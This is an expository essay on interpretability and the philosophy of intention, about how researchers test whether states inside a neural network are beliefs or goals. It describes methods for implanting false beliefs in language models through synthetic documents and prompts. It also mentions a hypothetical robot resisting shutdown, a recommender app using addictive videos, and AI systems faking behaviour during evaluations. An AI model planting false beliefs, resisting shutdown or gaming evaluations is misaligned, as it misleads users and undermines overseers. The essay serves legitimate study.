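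Later layers can also undo a change. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc at the fifth layer only, their probe found the original colour at the sixth. The later layer had restored it using information from earlier moves that they hadn't edited. The correction stopped only when they repeated the edit at later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares this arrangement to shared scratch paper, where several layers write parts of the board and others read it. Researchers may therefore be able to read the board from one layer but need to edit several to control it.

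The place and time of the edit also matter. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that Othello networks of various sizes encoded the board linearly but used this information only in certain layers and at certain points in the game. An investigator who edited the wrong layer would see no effect, even if the network used the board information in another layer.

A null result therefore shows only that this change, at this place, was not enough to alter this behaviour. It is stronger evidence if the same method succeeds on another state that the network is known to use, which shows that the method works. The investigator can strengthen it further by editing every layer, then training a new probe to check that no copy of the information remains. If the model's output still includes a request for identification after all this, the state probably didn't cause that request.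 It could still have guided something else, such as whether the model saved the customer's address.

### Implanting a false belief

An Othello position lasts for one move, but many beliefs are standing ones, like a person's belief that Paris is in France. Researchers have studied standing beliefs in language models by implanting false ones and looking for their consequences. This helps because the researchers know exactly what the model is supposed to believe.

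In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others contradicted recent events in its training data or were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most extreme contradicted basic knowledge. One example was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

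Their most successful method was to train the model further on documents written as if the false fact were true. A language model wrote these in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The training set had 40,000 of them, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the trained model wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared this method with stating the fact persuasively in the prompt and with editing selected weights directly.

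The researchers measured generality by giving the model tasks that depended on the false fact without mentioning it. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Models trained on the documents usually acted on the false fact, unless it was one of the extreme ones. Models with the fact in their prompt did too, but direct editing mostly failed to produce beliefs that carried over to other tasks.

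To test robustness, the researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models with the fact in their prompt often gave it up, while those trained on the documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Giving a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference.

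The researchers trained a probe on the models' internal representations of ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. It generally classified them as true, whether they had been implanted by training on documents or by prompting. But the prompted models abandoned these facts when challenged, so a "true" reading from a standard probe isn't enough to establish a stable belief.

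A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained probes to tell true from false on these and 20 untouched facts, leaving out one subject at a time for testing. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected traces of that style.

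Some of the implanted beliefs were also inconsistent. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Running only one of these tests would give a misleadingly simple result.

These experiments provide good evidence that a model can act on a false standing belief in many situations. They provide less evidence about which internal state is responsible, because training on 80,000 documents changes much more than one belief.

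### False facts in the prompt

Writing thousands of documents for every false fact is expensive, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked place in its prompt. Each training document was written as if a particular fact were true, and it followed a prompt containing that fact. They then tested the model, a version of Qwen3-8B, on facts it had not seen in training.

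A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt, because a model that writes "according to the facts provided" may only be reporting what someone told it. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the figure to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

When a user said twice that reliable sources contradicted the fact, models trained with the new method gave it up more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. But the new method changed unrelated behaviour less. It preserved most of a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, while training on a single fact damaged that ability.

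Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they make more likely at the output. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared often when the original model had a false fact in its prompt, but the trained model processed false facts much as it did true ones. This is consistent with belief, but it is a null result, so the model might still represent the fact as false in a form that the lens doesn't pick up.

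Finally, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. The belief rate rose further, but they had rewarded nearly the same behaviour that they measured. As they acknowledge, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. For the same reason, the shop's investigator should find out whether developers trained the model on the behaviour she plans to use as evidence.

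### Whether decisions fit the estimated beliefs

A single belief should guide many decisions, and researchers can test whether it does without looking inside the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested nine models this way in three settings. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease and should be tested for it, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

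Each setting had 500 cases, and the researchers asked for 16 responses to each case. Three were judgements of how likely something was, such as a probability between 0 and 1. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, including bets. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). A model that puts the probability at 25% should therefore take a bet that wins 4 points, where the threshold is 20%, and refuse one that wins 2, where it is 33.3%. Other questions presented the same thresholds as instructions or as the relative harm of a missed case.

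The researchers then assumed that one hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They treated *z* as the model's degree of belief and fitted this formula for each kind of decision:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The constants α and β can differ between decisions, but β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if β is 1 and α is the logarithm of 4, the odds of "yes" are four times the odds of *z*. A belief of 20% then gives a 50% chance of "yes", and a belief of 50% gives an 80% chance.

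After fitting the formulas, the researchers took new cases, estimated *z* from the probability judgements alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability judgements. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

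Simply asking the best models for a probability worked nearly as well, recovering over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other responses. Weaker models often required a stronger belief to say "yes" when the same choice was presented as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

The estimated belief also depended on the run. The researchers had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. Estimates from the same run generally predicted the model's decisions better than estimates from another run did.

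The number *z* is a statistical estimate, and the study didn't look for it in the models' activations. The fitted formulas would allow a precise test, however. If a direction in the activations represents the probability of disease, pushing the activations along it should shift all 13 decisions by the amounts the formulas predict, while an equal push in a random direction should not.

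## Telling a goal from other states that produce behaviour

A state that guides what a system does may be a goal rather than a belief. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations in the shop's model that represents "the courier has the parcel", and her interventions confirm that it affects the model's behaviour. The model might believe that the courier already has the parcel, or it might be trying to get the parcel to the courier. The pattern has the same content in both cases, so she needs another test to tell whether it is a belief or a goal.

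### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained the difference in *Intention* (1957) with two lists. A man goes round a shop with a list of things to buy, and a detective follows him, writing down what the man puts in his basket. Both lists may end up with the same words. But if the man's list says "butter" and he picks up margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he corrects it by going back for the butter. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in his list, and he corrects it by crossing the word out.

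Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's list, should change to match the world, while a goal, like the man's list, moves the system to change the world until it matches the goal.

In 1987 the philosopher Michael Smith gave a testable version of this distinction. On his account, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when a person perceives that it isn't, while a desire for it tends to persist and to move the person to bring it about. The researcher can create such a mismatch by having the tracking page report that the parcel is still in the warehouse. If the pattern fades and the model tells the customer about a delay, the pattern was probably a belief. If it persists and the model books a collection, it is a better candidate for a goal.

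Some states are neither purely beliefs nor purely goals. Millikan argued that a honeybee's dance both reports where the nectar is and sends other bees there. A pattern in the shop's model could likewise represent a customer as an impostor and directly trigger a request for identification. Other states are mere habits. If the model books a courier after every payment because booking always followed payment in its training, a courier usually collects the parcel. But the model would book a second courier even after the first had collected it.

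### How little can count as a goal

A thermostat has states with both directions of fit. Its metal strip bends to fit the room's temperature, while its heating changes the room's temperature to fit the dial. On Sartor's test, the bent strip is a belief that the room is too cold, since it covaries with the cold and enables the thermostat to react suitably. The dial's setting meets his first condition for a goal, because setting it to 20°C tends to bring the room to 20°C. His second condition is harder to apply, because a warm room stops the heating without changing the dial.

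In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, which Searle took as a sign of a serious mistake. Dennett later pointed out that the same device, with a different sensor and switch, could control the water in a tank, so nothing inside it ties its states to heat rather than water. He thought this would change as engineers gave the device more ways to sense and affect the temperature.

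Those additions would also make it more useful to ascribe a goal to the device. Saying that an ordinary thermostat "wants the room at 20°C" doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its wiring. If someone leaves a window open, the thermostat keeps the boiler running all night. A control system that closed the window, and switched to electric heaters when the boiler failed, would be much easier to predict from its goal than from its wiring. There is no sharp line between the two devices, but if an ordinary thermostat passes a proposed test for goals, passing that test can't establish much.

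### Purposes, rewards and prompts

A person who sets a thermostat to 20°C may want to save fuel, but the thermostat has no state directed at saving fuel. People can similarly confuse a trained network's goal with its designers' purpose, its training objective (the score that training is designed to raise) or the wording of its prompt.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss a network that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The designers wanted the network to collect the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When researchers later moved the coin, the network ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In training, running to the end had earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the reward alone didn't determine which the network would learn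 to pursue. Another network, trained with the coin in many different places, did go for the coin.

A prompt isn't a reliable guide to a model's goal either. Suppose a shop's managers want to stop thieves, the model's training rewarded high customer ratings, and the model is prompted to ask for proof of identity whenever an order looks suspicious. The model may try to keep the customer friendly, and ask for proof only when that won't annoy anyone. The managers' purpose, the reward and the prompt are all evidence about the model's goal, because they helped to shape it. But an investigator who treats the prompt as a statement of that goal makes the same mistake as one who assumes a variable named GOAL must represent a goal.

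### New routes around obstacles

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James suggested a test for purpose: whether something takes another route to the same end when its direct path is blocked. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet press against a card placed over it and don't move round its edge, whereas Romeo soon climbs a wall built between him and Juliet to reach her.

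An investigator can add obstacles to find out which result an agent keeps pursuing when it has to change its methods. Suppose Shop A complains that a purchasing agent was set on buying from Shop B and not just on buying a laptop. The investigator can block Shop B's website in a copy of the system and offer the same laptop at the same price from Shop A. If the agent buys from Shop A, then Shop B was only a means of getting the laptop. If it waits, retries and finally emails Shop B, it seems to have had the goal of buying from that shop.

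The obstacle should be one that the system hasn't met before. A programmer can write a list of fallback shops, and a network can learn standard detours in training, so coping with familiar obstacles may only show that the system has many habits. Failure is also ambiguous, because the system may lack the goal, or it may have the goal but not the ability to find a way round. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this ambiguity as one reason to look inside a system as well as at its behaviour.

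### If the result were guaranteed

Another test is whether the agent would still prefer its action if the result were guaranteed without it. Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

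Suppose Alice values her plants' growth at 10 and the effort of watering them at −1. Watering also wets the patio, which she doesn't care about. Watering is then worth 9 to her in total, and staying indoors is normally worth 0. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, staying indoors would be worth 10 and she wouldn't water them, so she intended the growth. If the patio were certain to get wet anyway but the plants still needed her, staying indoors would be worth 0 and she would still water them, so the wet patio is only a side effect.

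The definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, acting in order to bring about a result. Ward and colleagues imagine Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't have burned the garage if he had been going to get the money anyway, but he would have burned it even if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money and didn't directly intend to destroy the car. The definition also counts means as intended. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if it were going to stay on anyway.

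People often act for several reasons, so guaranteeing one result may not stop them. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5. Donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If one benefit is guaranteed even without donating, keeping her money is worth 4, so she would still donate. If two are guaranteed, keeping it is worth 8, so she wouldn't. Under the definition, she intends an outcome if it belongs to a set that would stop her from donating if guaranteed, and every outcome in that set is needed to stop her. Any two of the three benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. The charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about, is never needed, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

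### The sleeping viewer

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) had already used a guarantee of this kind to define intending to *affect* something. In one example, a doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, since he wouldn't have operated if surgery made no difference to that, but he didn't intend the death. The paper therefore adds a second step, which defines the intended outcome as the one with the highest expected value for the agent, among those the agent considers possible. For the doctor, that is the patient's survival.

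Ward and colleagues found a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step. Consider an app that recommends videos and earns points when the user watches. It can keep the user watching by showing addictive videos. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which earns even more points, but nothing the app shows can make this happen. The best possible outcome for the app is therefore a sleeping user. The second step implies that the app intends the "watching" that happens while the user is asleep but not the watching it causes with addictive videos, even though that is its reason for showing them.

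Ward and colleagues avoid both mistakes by applying the guarantee to each set of circumstances separately. If awake users were certain to keep watching, the app would have no reason to show them addictive videos, so it intends to keep them watching. A guarantee about sleeping users would change nothing, because the app keeps running no matter what it shows them.

Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on how the investigator divides up the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where hitting one person will stop it. If "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate facts in the investigator's model, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death, because the hit alone stops the trolley. If the model has one fact covering both, they intend the death too. The two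 researchers think the second model is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the person without killing him.

The answer then depends on how the agent itself sees the situation, which is hard to establish for a human defendant. In a neural network, an investigator could at least look for separate representations of the hit and the death. If she can change the representation of the death without changing that of the hit, she has some reason to model them as two facts.

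### The limits of behavioural tests

Applying these definitions directly requires knowing what the system believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore also offer a purely behavioural version, which is to guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the system changes what it does. When researchers put the coin right in front of the first CoinRun network, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for it to go there.

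They tried the same method on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When told to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It left out the hints if the user had already mentioned a banana, but still gave them if the user had mentioned an apple.

A third trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. On a literal reading, GPT-4 stopped because the user was certain to have the knowledge anyway, which would mean that it had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. They compare this to the case of a man who, driving to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle.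 Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the word "C-4" may have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful.

GPT-4's answers fit both explanations. A well-tested probe could help decide between them by showing whether the model represented the text as bomb-making instructions while first translating it.

A thermostat also passes the behavioural version, because it doesn't turn on the heating if the room is certain to stay at 20°C. Ward and colleagues accept that a very broad range of systems may count as having intentions under this version. They prove that it is equivalent to their main definition for a system that makes the best choice however its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems fall short of these conditions to varying degrees.

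Measuring more kinds of behaviour doesn't solve the problem. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria (purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence) and averaging the scores. A system with 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2, which puts it in the second-highest of the paper's five levels. The average might help a company decide how closely to supervise a system, which is its intended use, but it can't establish that the system had a particular goal. Chiappetta and Mahari haven't validated the scores, and they warn that systems could fake the relevant behaviour during an evaluation.

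Behaviour is still useful evidence, as it is when courts judge defendants, but with a neural network researchers can also look for the internal state that produces it.

### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each stands on a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned by trial and error to play on an 8×8 board with four boxes. Its designers hadn't given it any component for simulating future positions.

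The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, with "never" as an option for both. The network has 32 activations for each square in each of its three layers. Probes that read only one square's 32 activations from one layer did far better than probes that read the board itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares, though often with flaws such as a missing step.

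The routes changed much as James's criterion requires. In some puzzles the network first represented a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the short one was blocked. In others it changed which box would go to which marked square. Bush and colleagues also show the network adapting its routes in puzzles where walls appeared or disappeared. These are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how often the network changed its routes. More broadly, the routes improved with time. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves before starting, the probes' readings matched the network's later behaviour more and more closely.

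A representation of future moves might be only a forecast. A passenger can predict a driver's turns without influencing them, and one part of a network might predict what another part will do. The representation would then have the direction of fit of a belief. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the network's activations in puzzles that had a short solution and a longer one. Without edits, the network took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares along the short route, and its direction for the move into the long route to the square where that route began. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

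| Layer edited | Player's route, probe's directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe's directions | Box's route, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits were about as large as the others. Most of their success rates varied widely between sets of random directions, and the researchers tried only five sets. The gap in success rates between the random edits and the others is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked.

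So the network acted to make the edited route come true, as it should if the route is a plan. In Sartor's terms, following the route is like the laptop-buying agent's goal of ordering from Shop B, which served a further goal. The edits changed how the network got the boxes onto the marked squares, but in the successful cases it still got them there. Something else in the network must have kept it directed at that result, and Bush and colleagues didn't locate it. To locate it, researchers would have to find a state they could alter to make the network deliver boxes to unmarked squares as carefully as it had delivered them to marked ones.

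### A language model in a maze

Unlike the Sokoban network, which had only ever played one game, a language model usually gets its task from a prompt. Arghal and colleagues studied this situation with GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025. They gave it mazes drawn in text, with one symbol for each square, and told it to move from its position, A, to the goal, G, in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time. It made ten attempts at each of 300 mazes, which ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes.

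In the open grids, every step the model took was on a shortest path, compared with 66.6% of steps in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model therefore wasn't relying on a simple habit, like the CoinRun network's running to the right. But it could see every wall before its first move, so these mazes test its ability to find new routes less well than a wall appearing halfway through would.

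In mazes where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps were towards the key. In another set-up, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

The 67.3% is weaker evidence that the key attracted the model than the wasted steps are, because that path took no extra steps and a model unaffected by the key might choose it about half the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competed with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The prompt for these mazes also explained at some length how keys open doors, which could have had the same effect.

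Neither explanation requires that the model had the goal of getting the key. The guarantee test could help, because the prompt has a line stating whether the agent is already carrying a key. If researchers set this line to "yes" from the start and the model still heads for the key on the map, it is probably reacting to the symbol, not trying to have a key.

### Reading the model's map

A system that is mistaken about where things are can take a wrong step while still trying to reach the goal. To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before it began its written reasoning and trained probes on them to identify what was on each square. Non-linear probes got around 70% of squares right. Their highest accuracy was 75.7%, in 11×11 mazes, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers infer that the model encodes the maze non-linearly.

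Another possible explanation is how the probes were set up. Each probe received the activations together with the coordinates of one square. To decide whether the goal is at (3, 5), a probe has to compare those coordinates with the information about the goal's location in the activations, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. It could do badly even if the model stored the location in the simplest possible form, much as the first linear probes for Othello failed to distinguish black pieces from white. When the probes only had to estimate the distance to the goal, which required no such comparison, the linear ones did about as well as the non-linear ones.

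The map from the non-linear probe was blurred and tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction was still less than two steps from the true position on average, even in the largest mazes. It recorded the walls less reliably.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best route on each decoded map and compared it with the model's steps. On average, 82.5% of the steps were optimal on the decoded map. Of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were correct on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in fairly open ones. We would expect this if the model was trying to reach the goal but was partly wrong about the maze.

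However, the real maze was a slightly better guide to the model's steps, since about 87% were optimal there. The informative steps are those that were optimal on only one of the two maps. In 7×7 mazes, the published percentages imply that about 85 steps per 1,000 were optimal only in the real maze, and about 13 only on the decoded map. In 15×15 mazes, there were about 130 of each. The decoded map is therefore a poor account of what the model took the small mazes to be like, but a more plausible one for the large mazes. Some of the matches must also be luck, because there are only four possible steps and often two of them are optimal.

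The researchers allowed for the blur by considering several possible positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then fitted more of the model's steps than the real maze did. But considering several positions also gives each step more chances to count as correct, so the better fit is weak evidence.

They also trained probes to read the model's next ten steps. The best probe got the next step right 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% after it. Reading further ahead was much harder, and at best a probe got the first five steps all correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do this 0.1% of the time, though guessing the same direction five times would probably do better. This is much weaker evidence of a plan than Bush and colleagues found in the Sokoban network.

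### Changing the map

In preliminary interventions on 7×7 mazes, Arghal and colleagues copied activations into one run from another in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The paired mazes called for different steps, so a successful edit should have changed the model's choice. The choice never changed in 456 attempts at copying a single layer, but it did change when they copied all the layers at once, at least for activations at the maze itself or just before the answer.

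Copying every layer for the maze symbols replaces almost everything the model has computed from them, so it is close to showing the model a different maze. This confirms that the model responds to the maze but doesn't identify the state responsible. The model may still use its map even though copying single layers failed, since other layers may carry the same information. But because those copies failed, the link between the decoded map and the model's steps is so far only a correlation.

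| Condition in Sartor's test | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief: the state covaries with the situation | Partly met | Probes located the agent and the goal roughly, and the walls less reliably |
| Belief: the covariance enables a suitable reaction | Not met so far | The steps often fitted the decoded map, but editing one layer at a time never changed them |
| Goal: while the system has the state, it tends to achieve the result | Met only in behaviour | The model usually moved towards G, but nobody identified the state that made it do so |
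| Goal: success ends or changes the state | Untested | Each run ended when the model reached G |

The probes showed roughly where the model took G to be. That would be a belief even if the model used it, because a model told to avoid G would need the same information. To find the goal, researchers could give the model the same maze twice, telling it once to reach G and once to avoid it. Its map should be the same in both runs, but any state that carries the goal should differ. If copying the state that differs from the "avoid" run into the "reach" run made the model turn round and move away from G, researchers would have found a state that directs the model's movements and doesn't just record where G is.

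## Testing whether a goal is given up once it is achieved

A state that moves a system towards one result usually moves it towards others too. When a purchasing agent buys a laptop from Shop B, it also sends the shop a message, takes €879 out of the user's account and raises the shop's sales. While the agent has the state that leads to the purchase, it tends to bring about all of these results, so we can't use Sartor's first condition for a goal to identify which one the state was for. His other condition helps because the goal must also be the result that makes the state go away.

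An investigator can find out which result was the goal by testing a copy of the system in cases where one result occurs without the others. Suppose Shop B receives the order and rejects it. If the agent then tries another shop, its goal wasn't just to send Shop B a message. Or suppose the agent learns that a colleague has bought the same laptop for the user. If the agent stops, its goal was probably for the user to have the laptop. If it orders anyway, its goal may have been to make the purchase itself.

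### Russell's cycles of behaviour

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined an animal's desire by what ends its behaviour. A hungry animal is restless, sniffs about and goes to places where there is often food. Once it has eaten enough, it may lie down and sleep. Russell called such a series of movements a "behaviour-cycle" if it tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The cycle's purpose is the result that ends it, normally with a period of rest, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts.

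This definition doesn't require the animal to think of the result in advance. A bird building its first nest can't foresee the young it will raise there, and Russell thought an impulse drives each step. He believed his definitions also fit people. On this view, people can be wrong about their own desires, because only experience shows what will end a discomfort. If he was right, a chatbot's statement "I only want to help" is a claim about its behaviour, and its behaviour could show that the claim is false.

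Russell knew that the same pattern can occur without desire. An animal that falls off a cliff may struggle all the way down and then lie still, but nobody thinks it wanted to hit the ground. His explanation was that the fall is obviously mechanical and that animals that survive a fall tend not to repeat it. Sartor's test excludes the case more simply, because no internal state of the animal makes it fall.

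### The punch in the stomach

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that an account like Russell's had an absurd consequence. If a man wants an apple but loses his appetite when someone punches him in the stomach, the account implies that he wanted the punch, because the punch ended his desire.

Russell could call the punch an accident that interrupted the cycle. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020), argues that this reply is circular, because we can't tell which events are accidental interruptions until we know what the cycle was directed at. He says a desire can simply stop, as it does after the punch, or be satisfied, which involves pleasure or relief, or be fulfilled, meaning that what the person desired happens. Satisfaction and fulfilment can occur separately, since someone who wanted a ham sandwich may eat one and still be hungry, or may be happy after eating a cheese sandwich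 instead.

Software agents have no obvious counterpart to relief, so an investigator mainly has to tell whether a goal was achieved or simply ended. For example, a crash can end a purchasing agent's goal before the agent buys anything.

Sartor's first condition rules out an ordinary punch as the goal, even though the punch ended the desire for an apple. Wanting an apple doesn't tend to get people punched. A crash fails the condition for the same reason if the agent rarely crashes.

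The answer is weaker when the interruption is regular. Suppose an agent checks Shop B's price so often that the shop usually blocks it, and the agent deletes the task whenever a shop does this. While the agent has the state, it tends to cause a block, which then ends the state. Taken literally, Sartor's test implies that the agent has the goal of being blocked. Baumann agrees with the Russell scholar Nicholas Griffin, who considered a similar defence of Russell, based on what a discomfort tends to cause, and found it inadequate.

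The investigator can settle this case by adding an obstacle, such as making Shop B tolerate more frequent checks. An agent that aimed to get blocked would then have to check even more often. If the agent instead reads the price and places its order, the blocks were a side effect that happened to end its task.

Wittgenstein's more basic objection was that a wish already specifies what would fulfil it, even if that never happens, whereas we have to find out what will make the wish go away. In a program with a stored goal, the description "laptop under €900" specifies what would fulfil the goal, and the investigator can read it before the agent has bought anything. A neural network has no such label, so she has to infer what would fulfil the goal, partly from what ends the state.

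### When the agent is wrong about success

An agent can respond only to its information about whether it has succeeded, and that information can be wrong. For an agent with the goal of buying one laptop, there are four cases.

| Has it bought the laptop? | Does it believe so? | How this could happen | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The shop confirms the order | Drops the goal |
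| Yes | No | The confirmation goes missing | Keeps the goal and may order again |
| No | Yes | The shop sends a confirmation by mistake | Drops the goal too early |
| No | No | Every shop charges more than €900 | Keeps the goal and goes on looking |

If an agent wants one laptop and doesn't know it has already bought one because the confirmation is missing, we would expect it to order again. Read literally, Sartor's condition would make this evidence against the goal, because the state persists after the agent has succeeded. It makes more sense to require that the state ends when the system takes the result to be achieved, and that the system is usually right about this.

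An agent may order a second laptop because it missed the confirmation of the first order, or because it repeats the order whatever happens, like a faulty program that orders the same printer every morning. To find out which, the investigator can rerun the case with the confirmation restored. An agent that had the goal of buying one laptop should now stop after the first order, while one that works like the faulty program will order again.

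An agent can also stop because it mistakes something else for success. Suppose it receives a confirmation for a "laptop sleeve" and deletes the task. Its goal might have been to buy a laptop, in which case it made a mistake, or to buy anything with "laptop" in the name, in which case it succeeded. This is the disjunction problem again, for goals instead of beliefs. The investigator can tell the agent that the parcel contains only a sleeve. If it starts looking for a laptop again, that is good evidence that it made a mistake.

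Such mistakes are a particular risk in business software. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* that a tool can report success without confirming the resulting state of the records. In their example, assigning an asset to an employee also changes the asset's priority, which makes a later transfer violate company policy. Their system, E-Ledger, records the task's state and the evidence for each update. Such a record would help an investigator see what information the agent had received about its success when it stopped.

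### Persistent goals and kinds of commitment

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque made the agent's belief about success part of their definition of a persistent goal in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it has chosen that *p* should become true later, believes that *p* is false now, and won't give up the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. For an agent *x*, they write this as:

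P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*))

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". □¬*p* means that *p* is false from now on. BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means that if *b* ever becomes true, *a* becomes true no later than *b* does.

The BEFORE clause only stops the agent from giving up too early. The agent gives up the goal after succeeding because of two other parts of their theory. LATER *p* means that *p* is false now and will be true later, and an agent can choose only among futures that fit its beliefs. Once the agent believes that *p* is true, it can't choose a future in which *p* is false now, so it can no longer have the goal LATER *p*.

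The definition gives the right answer in all four cases in the table, since only the agent's beliefs determine when it drops the goal. It also lets the agent give up on an impossible task, which Sartor's test neither requires nor forbids. But an agent with such a goal would keep looking for a laptop even after the user had changed his mind, because the purchase would be neither complete nor impossible. Cohen and Levesque therefore also defined goals that depend on a further condition, such as the user's still wanting the laptop. The agent may drop such a goal when it believes the condition no longer holds.

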